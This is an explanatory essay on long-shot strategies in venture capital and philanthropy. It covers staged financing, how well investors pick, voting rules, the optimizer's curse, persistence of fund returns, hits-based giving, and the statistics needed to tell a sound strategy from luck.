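If a project fails the test, the investor walks away and loses only the price of the test. A 10% chance of gaining $890 is worth $89, so the test is worth buying at any price below $89.

The test saves the investor $110 nine times in ten, which cuts average spending on the project itself from $110 to $11. It doesn't make success any more likely, so the average payoff stays at $100. With a $50 test, the investor spends $61 on average, for an expected payoff of $1.64 per dollar spent.

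A test's value depends on how much it reveals. If half of all projects passed and a pass raised the odds from 1% to only 2%, the test would be worth $45, and it would be worth nothing if a pass left the odds at 1%.

Cheaper tests also make more expensive projects worth funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, use the same odds for an $11M project that could be worth $1B, where the test is worth up to $8.9M. If the test costs $5.5M, the project is worth funding at a cost of up to $45M. They report that trying out an internet business cost about $5M in the early 2000s and under $50,000 a decade later, partly because startups could rent computing power from Amazon. In the industries that benefited most, investors began backing younger founders and fewer repeat founders.

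Venture investors pay for such tests through staged financing. Each round funds the company to reach a milestone, such as a working product or its first customers. The investors then have the right, but not the obligation, to invest more. Their contracts often also let them replace the chief executive.

The example favors the investor by assuming that the second payment buys the same stake after the company passes the test as it would have bought before. But good news raises the company's price. If investors have to pay full value for the second stake, they profit only from the shares they bought when they paid for the test.

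### When staging kills good companies

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one project in ten still passes, but half of the projects that would have succeeded fail the test. A pass now raises the odds to 5%, and a failed test lowers them to about 0.56%. Continuing after a failed test would cost $110 and return about $56 on average, so the investor is right to stop, even though this means losing half of the winners. The test is worth $39 instead of $89.

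A company can also pass its test when nobody has money for the next stage. Investors call this financing risk. If 30% of the projects that pass can't raise the $110, the perfect test is worth only $62, so an investor who expects money to be scarce may not fund the first stage. Raising all the money at the start removes this risk, but it also removes the option to stop, so the investor again loses $10 on average.

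Startups are easier to test and sell early in some industries than in others. Kerr and colleagues point out that a biotech startup can often sell a drug to a pharmaceutical company after early results, when its chance of becoming a blockbuster has risen from, say, 0.1% to 5%. Patents protect the drug, and the buyer can check the science. An energy startup has fewer buyers at that stage and may need a large plant to show that its technology works.

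There is evidence that companies first funded in hot markets fail more often than others, but that the successful ones are worth more when they list or sell. Investors seem to make riskier bets when they expect the next funding round to be easy to raise.

Staging works only if investors stop funding failed projects. An investor might keep funding one to seem friendly to founders, or because a partner is attached to it. If investors kept funding half of the projects that failed the perfect test, it would cost them an average of $49.50 per project tested, more than half of the test's $89 value. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that organizations that find it hard to stop will choose safer projects. According to Kerr and colleagues, some of the best venture firms are among the most likely to abandon projects, which fits the heavy losses that Dixon found in the best funds.

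### How well can investors pick?

Kerr and colleagues studied the records of a large, successful venture firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Companies that returned more than 3x had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of the rest. In a group of angel investors, who invest their own money, the correlation was below 0.1.

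Even a correlation this weak could be worth a lot when hits are rare. Suppose 3% of a firm's companies return 50x, and the correlation between scoring above average and being a hit is 0.1. The hit rate is then 4.7% in the better-scored half and 1.3% in the other. If misses return nothing, the expected value is 2.4x in the first half and 0.6x in the second. Reliably detecting a correlation that small takes nearly 800 investments, more than most firms make. The scores therefore rule out strong picking ability in that firm, but a weak and still profitable ability could have gone unnoticed.

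Jang and Kaplan's *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (2025) examines an earlier part of the process. An early-stage investor in Chicago gave them records of 8,815 deals it had considered from 2015 to 2021. The investor studied 366 of them closely and funded 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up how much venture money each company had raised by March 2024, and which had apparently failed. The table leaves out companies the investor rejected for being outside the Midwest.

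| | Companies | Raised at least $1M | Raised at least $10M | Raised at least $25M | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not studied closely | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Studied but not funded | 244 | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Funded | 114 | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

Companies did better at each step of the selection. The investor's help could explain some of the difference between the last two rows, but the investor made small investments, averaging $110,000, and rarely took board seats. It didn't invest in the companies in the second row, so its help can't explain why they did better than those in the first.

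These findings are consistent with the 0.1 correlation because the two studies measure different choices. Jang and Kaplan's investor sorted thousands of companies, many of them plainly unsuitable. The partners at Kerr's firm ranked companies they had already decided to fund, so most of the obvious differences were gone. An investor can be good at rejecting weak companies and still have little idea which of the remaining ones will return 50x. The hit rates in venture records, such as the 4% of financings that reached 10x, already include any benefit from this sorting.

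Money raised is also an imperfect measure of success. Jang and Kaplan report multiples for 89 investments. The 26 companies that had raised at least $10M averaged 4.1x by the end of 2022, and the other 63 averaged 2.5x. One of those 63 had raised less than $1M and met none of the fundraising thresholds in the table, but a buyer paid almost 70 times the investment for it. Without it, the group would have averaged about 1.4x. If the investor had put equal sums into all 89 companies, that one would have supplied more than a quarter of the proceeds.

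The investor may also have focused on the wrong things. It scored the 366 companies on team, market, product and prospects for an exit. High team scores predicted which companies would raise $1M but not which would raise $10M, while high product scores predicted which would raise $10M and $25M. Companies with high scores for both product and market were about 28 percentage points more likely to raise $10M. Choosing companies by those two scores would have done slightly better than the investor's own decisions, although Jang and Kaplan tested this rule on the same deals they used to find it.

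Judges can favor founders they have something in common with. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses every score from an accelerator, a program that invests in batches of very young companies and trains their founders. Judges working alone gave scores 8% to 11% higher to startups with a founder who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. The effect disappeared once the judges interviewed founders together and discussed them.

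Some investors also get to choose from better companies. Jackson and Strebulaev found that investors who narrowly made the *Forbes* Midas List, a ranking of top venture capitalists, gained more access to highly valued startups as a result. An investor's results can therefore improve without any change in their judgment.

### Lower prices, fewer losses or bigger wins

In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a venture fund, argues that investors gain more from paying lower prices and avoiding total losses than from an equal percentage improvement in finding extreme winners. This conflicts with the Babe Ruth argument that the size of the wins matters most, which Dixon supports by writing that the best funds "either hit big or miss big".

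Shane imagines a fund that puts $1M into each of 100 companies. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8x, ten return 5x, four return 18x and one returns 50x. He puts the total at $260M, but the payoffs he lists add up to $217M, or 2.17x. The table starts from $217M and ignores taxes and fees. In the table, any additional winners replace companies that would have returned nothing.

| Change | Proceeds | Gain |
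|---|---|---|
| None | $217M | |
| Pay 10% less for every stake | $241M | 11% |
| 10% fewer total losses, with the six rescued companies returning 1x | $223M | 3% |
| 10% fewer total losses, with the six rescued companies returning 1.8x | $228M | 5% |
| 10% more winners at 50x | $222M | 2% |
| 10% more winners at both 18x and 50x | $229M | 6% |
| One more winner at 50x | $267M | 23% |
| Stake back on all 60 total losses | $277M | 28% |
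| All five winners at 18x or more return 70x | $445M | 105% |

Shane is right about price, because paying 10% less raises every multiple by 11%. His case on losses is weaker. He says that a 10% improvement in losses raises after-tax returns by 10% to 12%, but the six rescued companies would have to return about 4x on average to do that, and he describes them as modest successes. If they returned 1.8x each, the gain would be 5%, or under 6% if the investor pays 23.8% tax on gains and can't deduct losses.

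His figure for winners is low because he counts only the 50x company. Ten percent more winners then means a tenth of another such company, which adds 2% to the total return. If the four 18x companies also count as winners, the gain is 6%, slightly more than the gain from turning six failures into companies that return 1.8x.

Equal percentage improvements also don't necessarily take equal effort. One more 50x winner adds about as much as turning 28 total losses into 1.8x returns. Whether finding that winner is easier depends on how well an investor can pick, and Shane considers the evidence for picking extreme winners thin. The investor Jang and Kaplan studied did much better than a 10% improvement, however. The companies it funded were more than twice as likely to raise $25M as those it evaluated and rejected, though raising money doesn't guarantee a return for investors.

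The Babe Ruth argument explains the differences between funds better than Shane's does. Without its five largest winners, Shane's fund would return only 0.95x. It would return $195M if those five made 20x each, about the average home run in Dixon's good funds, and $445M if they made 70x, about the average in the great ones. Getting the stake back on every failure would add only $60M. But Shane's advice may still be more useful, because any investor can refuse to overpay, but none can decide to have 70x winners.

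Paying less helps only if the company is just as good, and a company may be cheap because it is worse. AngelList's *Do Startup Valuations Matter for Investment Returns* found that the most expensive fifth of seed deals typically cost about five times as much as the cheapest fifth, with no apparent difference in performance. Walker's *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* (2026) found that companies with high seed valuations became unicorns more often. The investor Jang and Kaplan studied turned down 195 deals because the price was too high, and those companies were more likely than others to raise $10M or $25M later, though some were probably more advanced to begin with.

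Hard bargaining can also drive founders to another investor. In Shane's fund, the gain from paying 10% less disappears if doing so creates an 18% chance of losing each of the five best companies and backing a total loss instead.

Staging reduces the money a fund loses on failures but doesn't prevent them. Suppose the fund pays each company in two halves and refuses the second half to 30 of the 60 that will fail. It then invests $85M instead of $100M and still receives $217M, a 2.55x return. That is a larger gain than Shane's 10% improvements bring, but it assumes that the fund pays the same price per share for both halves and never refuses the second half to a winner.

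### Why one enthusiast can be enough

Missing a 50x winner costs an investor far more than backing a company that fails, so a firm's voting rule matters. Suppose one of ten partners thinks a company has a 30% chance of returning 50x, and the other nine think it has none. If the firm has no reason to trust any partner more than another, it can use their average estimate of 3%, which gives an expected value of 1.5x. The investment is worth making, but it would lose a vote by nine to one.

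Firms have missed famous winners when their members disagreed. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) reports that Fred Wilson and his senior colleagues doubted Airbnb when they turned it down, but junior members of the team were enthusiastic. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes how the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson decided it had missed too many successful companies by requiring too much agreement, and began to let a single vote approve a deal.

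Many large firms have similar rules. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms, and 35 replied. For seed investments, 60% let one partner approve a deal whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone vetoed it. For the next rounds, only 20% let one partner decide, and most of the rest used some form of majority or consensus. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper, reports that the firms said they use the rule to catch outliers.

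The change between stages makes sense because seed returns are more skewed. Malenko and colleagues found, in Correlation Ventures' data on rounds with known results, that at least three-quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, while the best 1% returned 125x or more. From Series C onwards, the best 1% returned 20x or more, so an investor who misses one gives up much less.

Their model explains why a majority vote would miss the largest winners. A company's value is the sum of many qualities, such as its technology, team and market, and each partner can judge one of them. If the qualities vary like heights, a very valuable company is usually good at most things, and a majority will spot it. But if they follow a power law, a very high total usually comes from one extraordinary quality, and only the partner who judges that quality will see anything special.

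In a numerical version, five partners each judge one of 20 qualities. The table shows how often an investment returns 10x or more under three voting rules.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance that an investment returns 10x or more | Chance of at least one in 25 investments |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| Three | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Five | 0.65% | 15% |

Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that they exaggerate the gap by assuming the qualities are unrelated. The rule also works only if partners want what is best for the firm. If they care enough about their own projects, they will push through bad ones, and a majority vote works better.

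Partners may also vote differently when the voting rule changes. In the model, a partner whose vote alone can commit the firm's money wants a stronger reason to say yes than one who needs others to agree. A firm that lowers the number of votes required may therefore approve fewer additional deals than it expects.

Fitzgerald and Ray tested the idea on their accelerator, which ranked startups by average score. They compared 48 startups it chose with 63 it didn't choose but would have if it had ranked them by highest single score. The 48 were less likely to go out of business and later raised more money. But there was some evidence that the 63 included more very large successes, as the model predicts. The comparison is biased toward ranking by average score, because only the 48 received money and training from the accelerator.

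Gius found that disagreement among judges can be a good sign. He studied 2,650 startups in 67 competitions, in which at least three judges separately scored each startup. Among startups with the same average score, those whose judges disagreed more went on to raise more money, earn more revenue and have more successful exits, without failing more often. This held only for startups with unusual ideas. Gius suggests that competitors quickly copy ideas that everyone likes. Malenko and colleagues would instead expect the judges to disagree because each sees a different strength.

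An investor can't tell from missed winners alone whether one enthusiastic partner should be enough to approve a deal. The venture firm Bessemer publishes a list of successful companies it turned down, including Google. To judge the rule, it would also have to list every company that failed after one partner wanted to back it and the others rejected it.

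## How can a sound long-shot strategy be told from a lucky one?

Hits are so rare that even an investor who records every bet learns little from the results for years. Three 50x hits in 100 bets suggest a hit rate of 3%. But a strategy with a true rate of 0.6% would produce three or more hits one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 8.5% would produce three or fewer equally often. Those rates are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. At 50x per hit, the expected value is 0.3x at the low end, which loses most of the money, and 4.3x at the high end.

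| Record | 95% interval for the hit rate | Expected value if hits pay 50x |
|---|---|---|
| No hits in 30 bets | 0% to 11.6% | 0x to 5.8x |
| 3 hits in 100 bets | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0.3x to 4.3x |
| 30 hits in 1,000 bets | 2.0% to 4.3% | 1.0x to 2.1x |

Thirty hits in 1,000 bets are barely enough to rule out a strategy that breaks even. The intervals also assume the 50x return is known, but the size of the winners is usually harder to estimate than their number.

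### How many bets it takes

An investor might only need to know whether the true hit rate is 3%, which makes money at 50x, or 2%, which breaks even. The usual standard for such a test allows a 5% chance of mistaking the 2% strategy for a better one, and asks for an 80% chance of recognizing the 3% strategy. The number of bets needed is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.02))² ≈ 1,400

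The square roots are the standard deviations of a single bet's result at each hit rate, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. In 1,400 bets, a 2% strategy averages 28 hits and has about a 5% chance of reaching 37, while a 3% strategy averages 42 and has about an 80% chance of reaching 37.

A firm that backs 20 companies a year would need 70 years to make 1,400 bets, and then about another decade to see how the last ones turn out. Because startups also boom and fail together, the firm would need more than 1,400 bets.

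The difficulty arises mostly because hits are rare. A strategy that returns 5x on 30% of its bets has the same expected value as the 3% strategy, and one that returns 5x on 20% breaks even. Yet it takes only about 110 bets to tell the 30% hit rate from the 20% one. Larger differences are also easier to detect. About 240 bets will distinguish a 3% hit rate from a 1% rate, which would lose half the money if each hit returned 50x.

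Limited partners rarely see even 240 bets before they have to decide on a manager's next fund. Suppose one manager in ten has a 3% hit rate and the other nine have 1%. One manager's first fund makes 30 bets, gets two hits at 50x and returns 3.3x. A 3% manager is about five times as likely to get this result as a 1% manager, but there are nine times as many 1% managers. The result raises the chance that this is a 3% manager from 10% to 36%, so luck is still the more likely explanation.

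### When a good strategy looks bad

Survivorship bias makes long shots look better than they are to people who hear about other investors' results. People who learn from their own results tend to underestimate long shots, because most short runs of bets contain fewer wins than the long-run rate predicts. If many investors each make 20 bets with a 3% hit rate, about 54% of them will have no hits, so the strategy will look to them as if it never works. The rest will see a hit rate of at least 5%, and the average across all the investors will still be 3%.

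Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguished choices in which people read the odds, as on a drug-package insert, from choices in which they have only their own experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive. People give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, but tend to act as if they give them too little when they learn from experience. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the sure loss at first but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback, presumably because they had usually lost nothing on it.

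Psychologists disagree about why people underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's argument that the cause is sampling, since people who try something a few times probably won't see the rare event. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling isn't the whole cause. An investor can correct a sampling problem by studying a larger record, such as the thousands of financings that Correlation Ventures has counted. If people also give too little weight to rare wins they have seen, a larger record won't be enough, and investors will need to commit to a rule in advance.

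Experience doesn't always lead people to underrate long shots. Racetrack bettors can watch results all day and still overpay for horses at long odds, perhaps because the odds are always on display. Someone reading a startup's pitch may likewise overrate its 3% chance of success, then underrate the same 3% after watching 20 startups fail.

An investor who gives up after 20 straight failures will often abandon a good strategy. This rule would eliminate 82% of strategies with a 1% success rate, but also 54% of those with a 3% rate. If the two kinds were equally common, 20 straight failures would lower the chance of having a 3% strategy only from 50% to 40%. Lowering that chance to 11% would take 100 straight failures.

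### Why the best-looking bets disappoint

Investors also introduce an error when they choose among bets, even if their estimates are unbiased. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the bet with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overrated.

Two decision analysts at Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes their example of three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get zero.

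The error shrinks when the options differ more, because the best one then stands out. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Both results come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). A simulation mistake in the original paper had made the curse look less than half as large at a separation of one standard deviation.

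Venture investors compare far more than three options. Suppose an investor assesses 100 startups that each have a 3% chance of returning 50x, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best-looking startup will appear to have a 5.5% chance, so the investor will expect about 2.8x from it but get 1.5x on average. If the errors are twice as large, the best-looking startup will appear to have an 8% chance and an expected value of 4x, though its true expected value is still 1.5x. So the investor overrates the best-looking startup most when the estimates are least certain, as they are for the youngest companies.

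The remedy is to move every estimate towards the average for bets of its kind, and to move the least certain ones furthest. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author published a similar method a year after Smith and Winkler. In the simplest version,

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

where the weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Say that startups are worth 0.8x on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4x, and an investor is choosing between two of them.

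| | Young startup | Older startup |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's estimate | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.8x | 0.2x |
| Weight on the estimate | 20% | 80% |
| Adjusted estimate | 1.24x | 1.76x |

The young startup looked better by 1x, but the older one is the better bet. To use the formula, the investor has to know the average and spread of startups' true values, which nobody knows well. The formula also assumes that those values follow a bell curve. If a few young startups really are worth 20x, it would cut a correct 20x estimate of one of them to 4.6x.

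A portfolio that returns less than its manager forecast may still be sound, because investments chosen for having the highest estimates tend to be overestimated. Limited partners face the same problem when they choose the manager with the best record.

### Do early winners keep winning?

If skill matters, managers who do well early should keep doing well, and in venture capital they do, up to a point. Earlier research found correlations of up to nearly 0.7 between the returns of one venture fund and those of the same firm's next fund. Mutual funds show almost no such pattern.

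In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) looked for the cause in individual investments. They followed American venture firms that had backed at least 11 companies, using investments made from 1961 to 2008 and results up to 2016. About 20% of the investments ended in a stock-market listing. For each additional listing among a firm's first ten companies, the listing rate among all its later companies was about 1.5 percentage points higher. One more listing in ten is a 10-percentage-point lead in the early listing rate, so about 85% of an early lead disappears. A firm that began with four listings would take only about three more of its next 100 companies public than a firm that began with two.

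About half of the remaining advantage came from where and when the firms invested. When Nanda and colleagues compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage, each extra early listing added only 0.8 points. The advantage disappeared after about 60 companies, or three to four funds at the average of 18 companies each. This was mainly because the firms' success rates converged, though some weak firms had also dropped out by then.

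To separate skill from luck, the researchers replaced each firm's early success with that of other firms that had invested in the same kinds of companies at the same time. Those other firms' results predicted the firm's later success just as well as its own did. Starting in a good place at a good time seems to have mattered more than picking or advising companies well. When the early winners moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than anyone else.

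Early success changed which deals firms could get into. Successful firms joined larger groups of investors and moved away from first rounds, where companies are hardest to judge. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining advantage. Founders can often choose their investors, and Nanda and colleagues cite a finding by Hsu that founders accept lower valuations from firms with more prestige. A firm that was merely lucky can then get better companies at lower prices, which gives it a real advantage.

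This is good evidence against large, lasting differences in picking ability, but it measures listings and sales instead of returns, so a firm whose rare winners are much larger than other firms' would look ordinary. Limited partners may not care where the advantage comes from, since they would still do better for a few funds with firms that succeeded early, if they could get in and those firms didn't charge more.

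Many venture capitalists never have a successful investment. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, collected the records of 16,425 American venture capitalists who had made at least one investment. They counted an investment as a success if the company went public, reached a $1 billion valuation or sold for at least five times the money it had raised. By that standard, 62% of the investors had no successes. An earlier count by the same researchers covered only middle- and top-level professionals and accepted a sale at twice the entry cost as a success. It found that 46% of 12,069 had none, according to Slashdot's *Nearly Half of US Venture Capital Professionals in Middle To Senior Positions* (2025).

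Chance explains most of those figures. The median investor in the 2026 study had made only four investments, and about 16% of all the investments succeeded. At that rate, an investor has a 51% chance of having no successes after four investments and an 84% chance after one. A third of the investments were also made in 2020 or later, so many had not had time to succeed.

Luck alone would also produce some of the concentration at the top, where 5% of the investors made 90% of the net profits. There is some evidence that luck is not the only cause. In an analysis where the average success rate was 14%, an investment was 6.7 percentage points more likely to succeed if the investor already had at least five successes than if they had none. Jackson and Strebulaev take this as a sign of skill, but their test of the *Forbes* Midas List suggests that fame brings better deals.

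They also found that fund managers with some backgrounds, such as having founded a successful startup, made more successful investments but did not earn higher net returns for their limited partners. They suggest that successful managers may keep the extra gains by charging more, or that the data on fund returns are too limited to show a difference.

### Long shots in philanthropy

Charitable funders make long-shot bets too, and it is even harder to tell whether theirs are sound. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Holden Karnofsky described an approach called hits-based giving, in which the organization was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. The organization valued a $1M grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as highly as one certain to prevent 500.

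Karnofsky's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving more than a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded the early research that led to the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible, but argued that he wasn't choosing from a huge number of cases because the donors he named would have been on short lists of the prominent philanthropists in their fields. That limits the number of donors, but the hit rate depends on how many grants each donor made.

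Grantmakers face the same statistical problem as venture capitalists. Suppose a funder makes $1M grants, each success prevents 5,000 deaths, and the true hit rate is either 10% or 5%. Preventing a death costs $2,000 at the 10% rate and $4,000 at the 5% rate. It would take about 150 grants to tell which rate is right, and some of the results might take decades.

Grants also have no market price or agreed payoff. Anyone can check that a startup returned 50x, but the value of a successful grant depends on what would have happened without it and on how the evaluator values the result. A grant can also do harm, so the loss can exceed the money granted. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause.

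In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that without good selection, hits-based giving would amount to random giving, which might do worse than the best charities already known. He also suspected that venture capital's reputation for this strategy was a product of survivorship bias. One version of the test he proposed would take the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up their hits and divide by all the money they had spent. He offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would do the research.

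Under a revised plan, two people would have ranked 40 grants from funders with different approaches, without knowing who had funded each one. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the project wasn't feasible. Most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and existing records typically began after 2000, so there was no accessible list of grants from which to count the successes.

A commenter on his post raised another doubt, that venture firms may succeed because prestigious investors attract the best founders. Nanda and colleagues' results support this. A foundation might copy a venture firm's tolerance for failure but lack the access to the best founders that makes that tolerance worthwhile.

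Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* answers some of the criticism. It says that the organization won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like, and that staff forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. It also gives a practical answer to the optimizer's curse by noting that the organization's estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper.

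It also names hits and disappointments. The hits include early support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory before he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The disappointments include malaria research that has not yet saved lives and pandemic-preparedness proposals that mostly never received funding. But these examples are too few to calculate a hit rate. There is also no agreed way to compare benefits to hens with deaths prevented by malaria nets, so two people with the complete list of grants could still disagree about whether the strategy worked.

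Karnofsky accepted that his approach would often look overconfident from outside, but he listed some observable differences. Unlike a good hits-based funder, an arrogant one claims certainty, doesn't study the case against its ideas and may be willing to deceive people. These signs help rule funders out, but they can't confirm that a strategy is sound, since a modest, honest and well-informed funder can still have a hit rate that is too low.

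### What outsiders can check early

Limited partners and donors can find out whether an investor is following its stated strategy long before anyone can verify a 3% hit rate, which takes more than a few years.

The most useful evidence is a set of forecasts that the investor wrote down before each bet, with a probability, an expected payoff and a date. Forecasts of hits take too long to test, so the investor should also forecast more common events. Suppose about 25% of comparable startups raise another round within two years, and an investor claims that 40% of their picks will. Testing that claim takes about 56 companies, compared with 1,400 for hits by the same standard. Partners at one firm recorded their scores, which is the only reason Kerr and colleagues could show how little those scores predicted.

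An outsider can check entry valuations on the day of purchase. CFA Institute counts them among the few things that early-stage investors control, unlike market cycles or the eventual sale price. A manager who starts buying at valuations of $25M instead of $10M, without forecasting a higher hit rate or larger exits, is making a worse bet, regardless of how the fund currently values its holdings.

The list of bets must also be complete, including small personal investments, abandoned funds and companies that closed early. Among the 1,000 imaginary funds with a 1% hit rate, only 36 had two or more hits at 50x, but in any group of five such funds, there is a 17% chance that at least one did. A manager who shows only the best of the five looks far more skilled than the full record suggests.

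Intermediate results, such as revenue or a new funding round, arrive sooner than exits but are easier to misread. A rising market lifts good and bad companies together, and a company can raise a lot of money without ever returning any to its investors. Comparing each company with others that raised money in the same year, industry, region and stage, as Nanda and colleagues do, partly solves this. If half of a manager's companies have raised another round, but so have half of their peers, the manager has shown only that it was a good time to invest.
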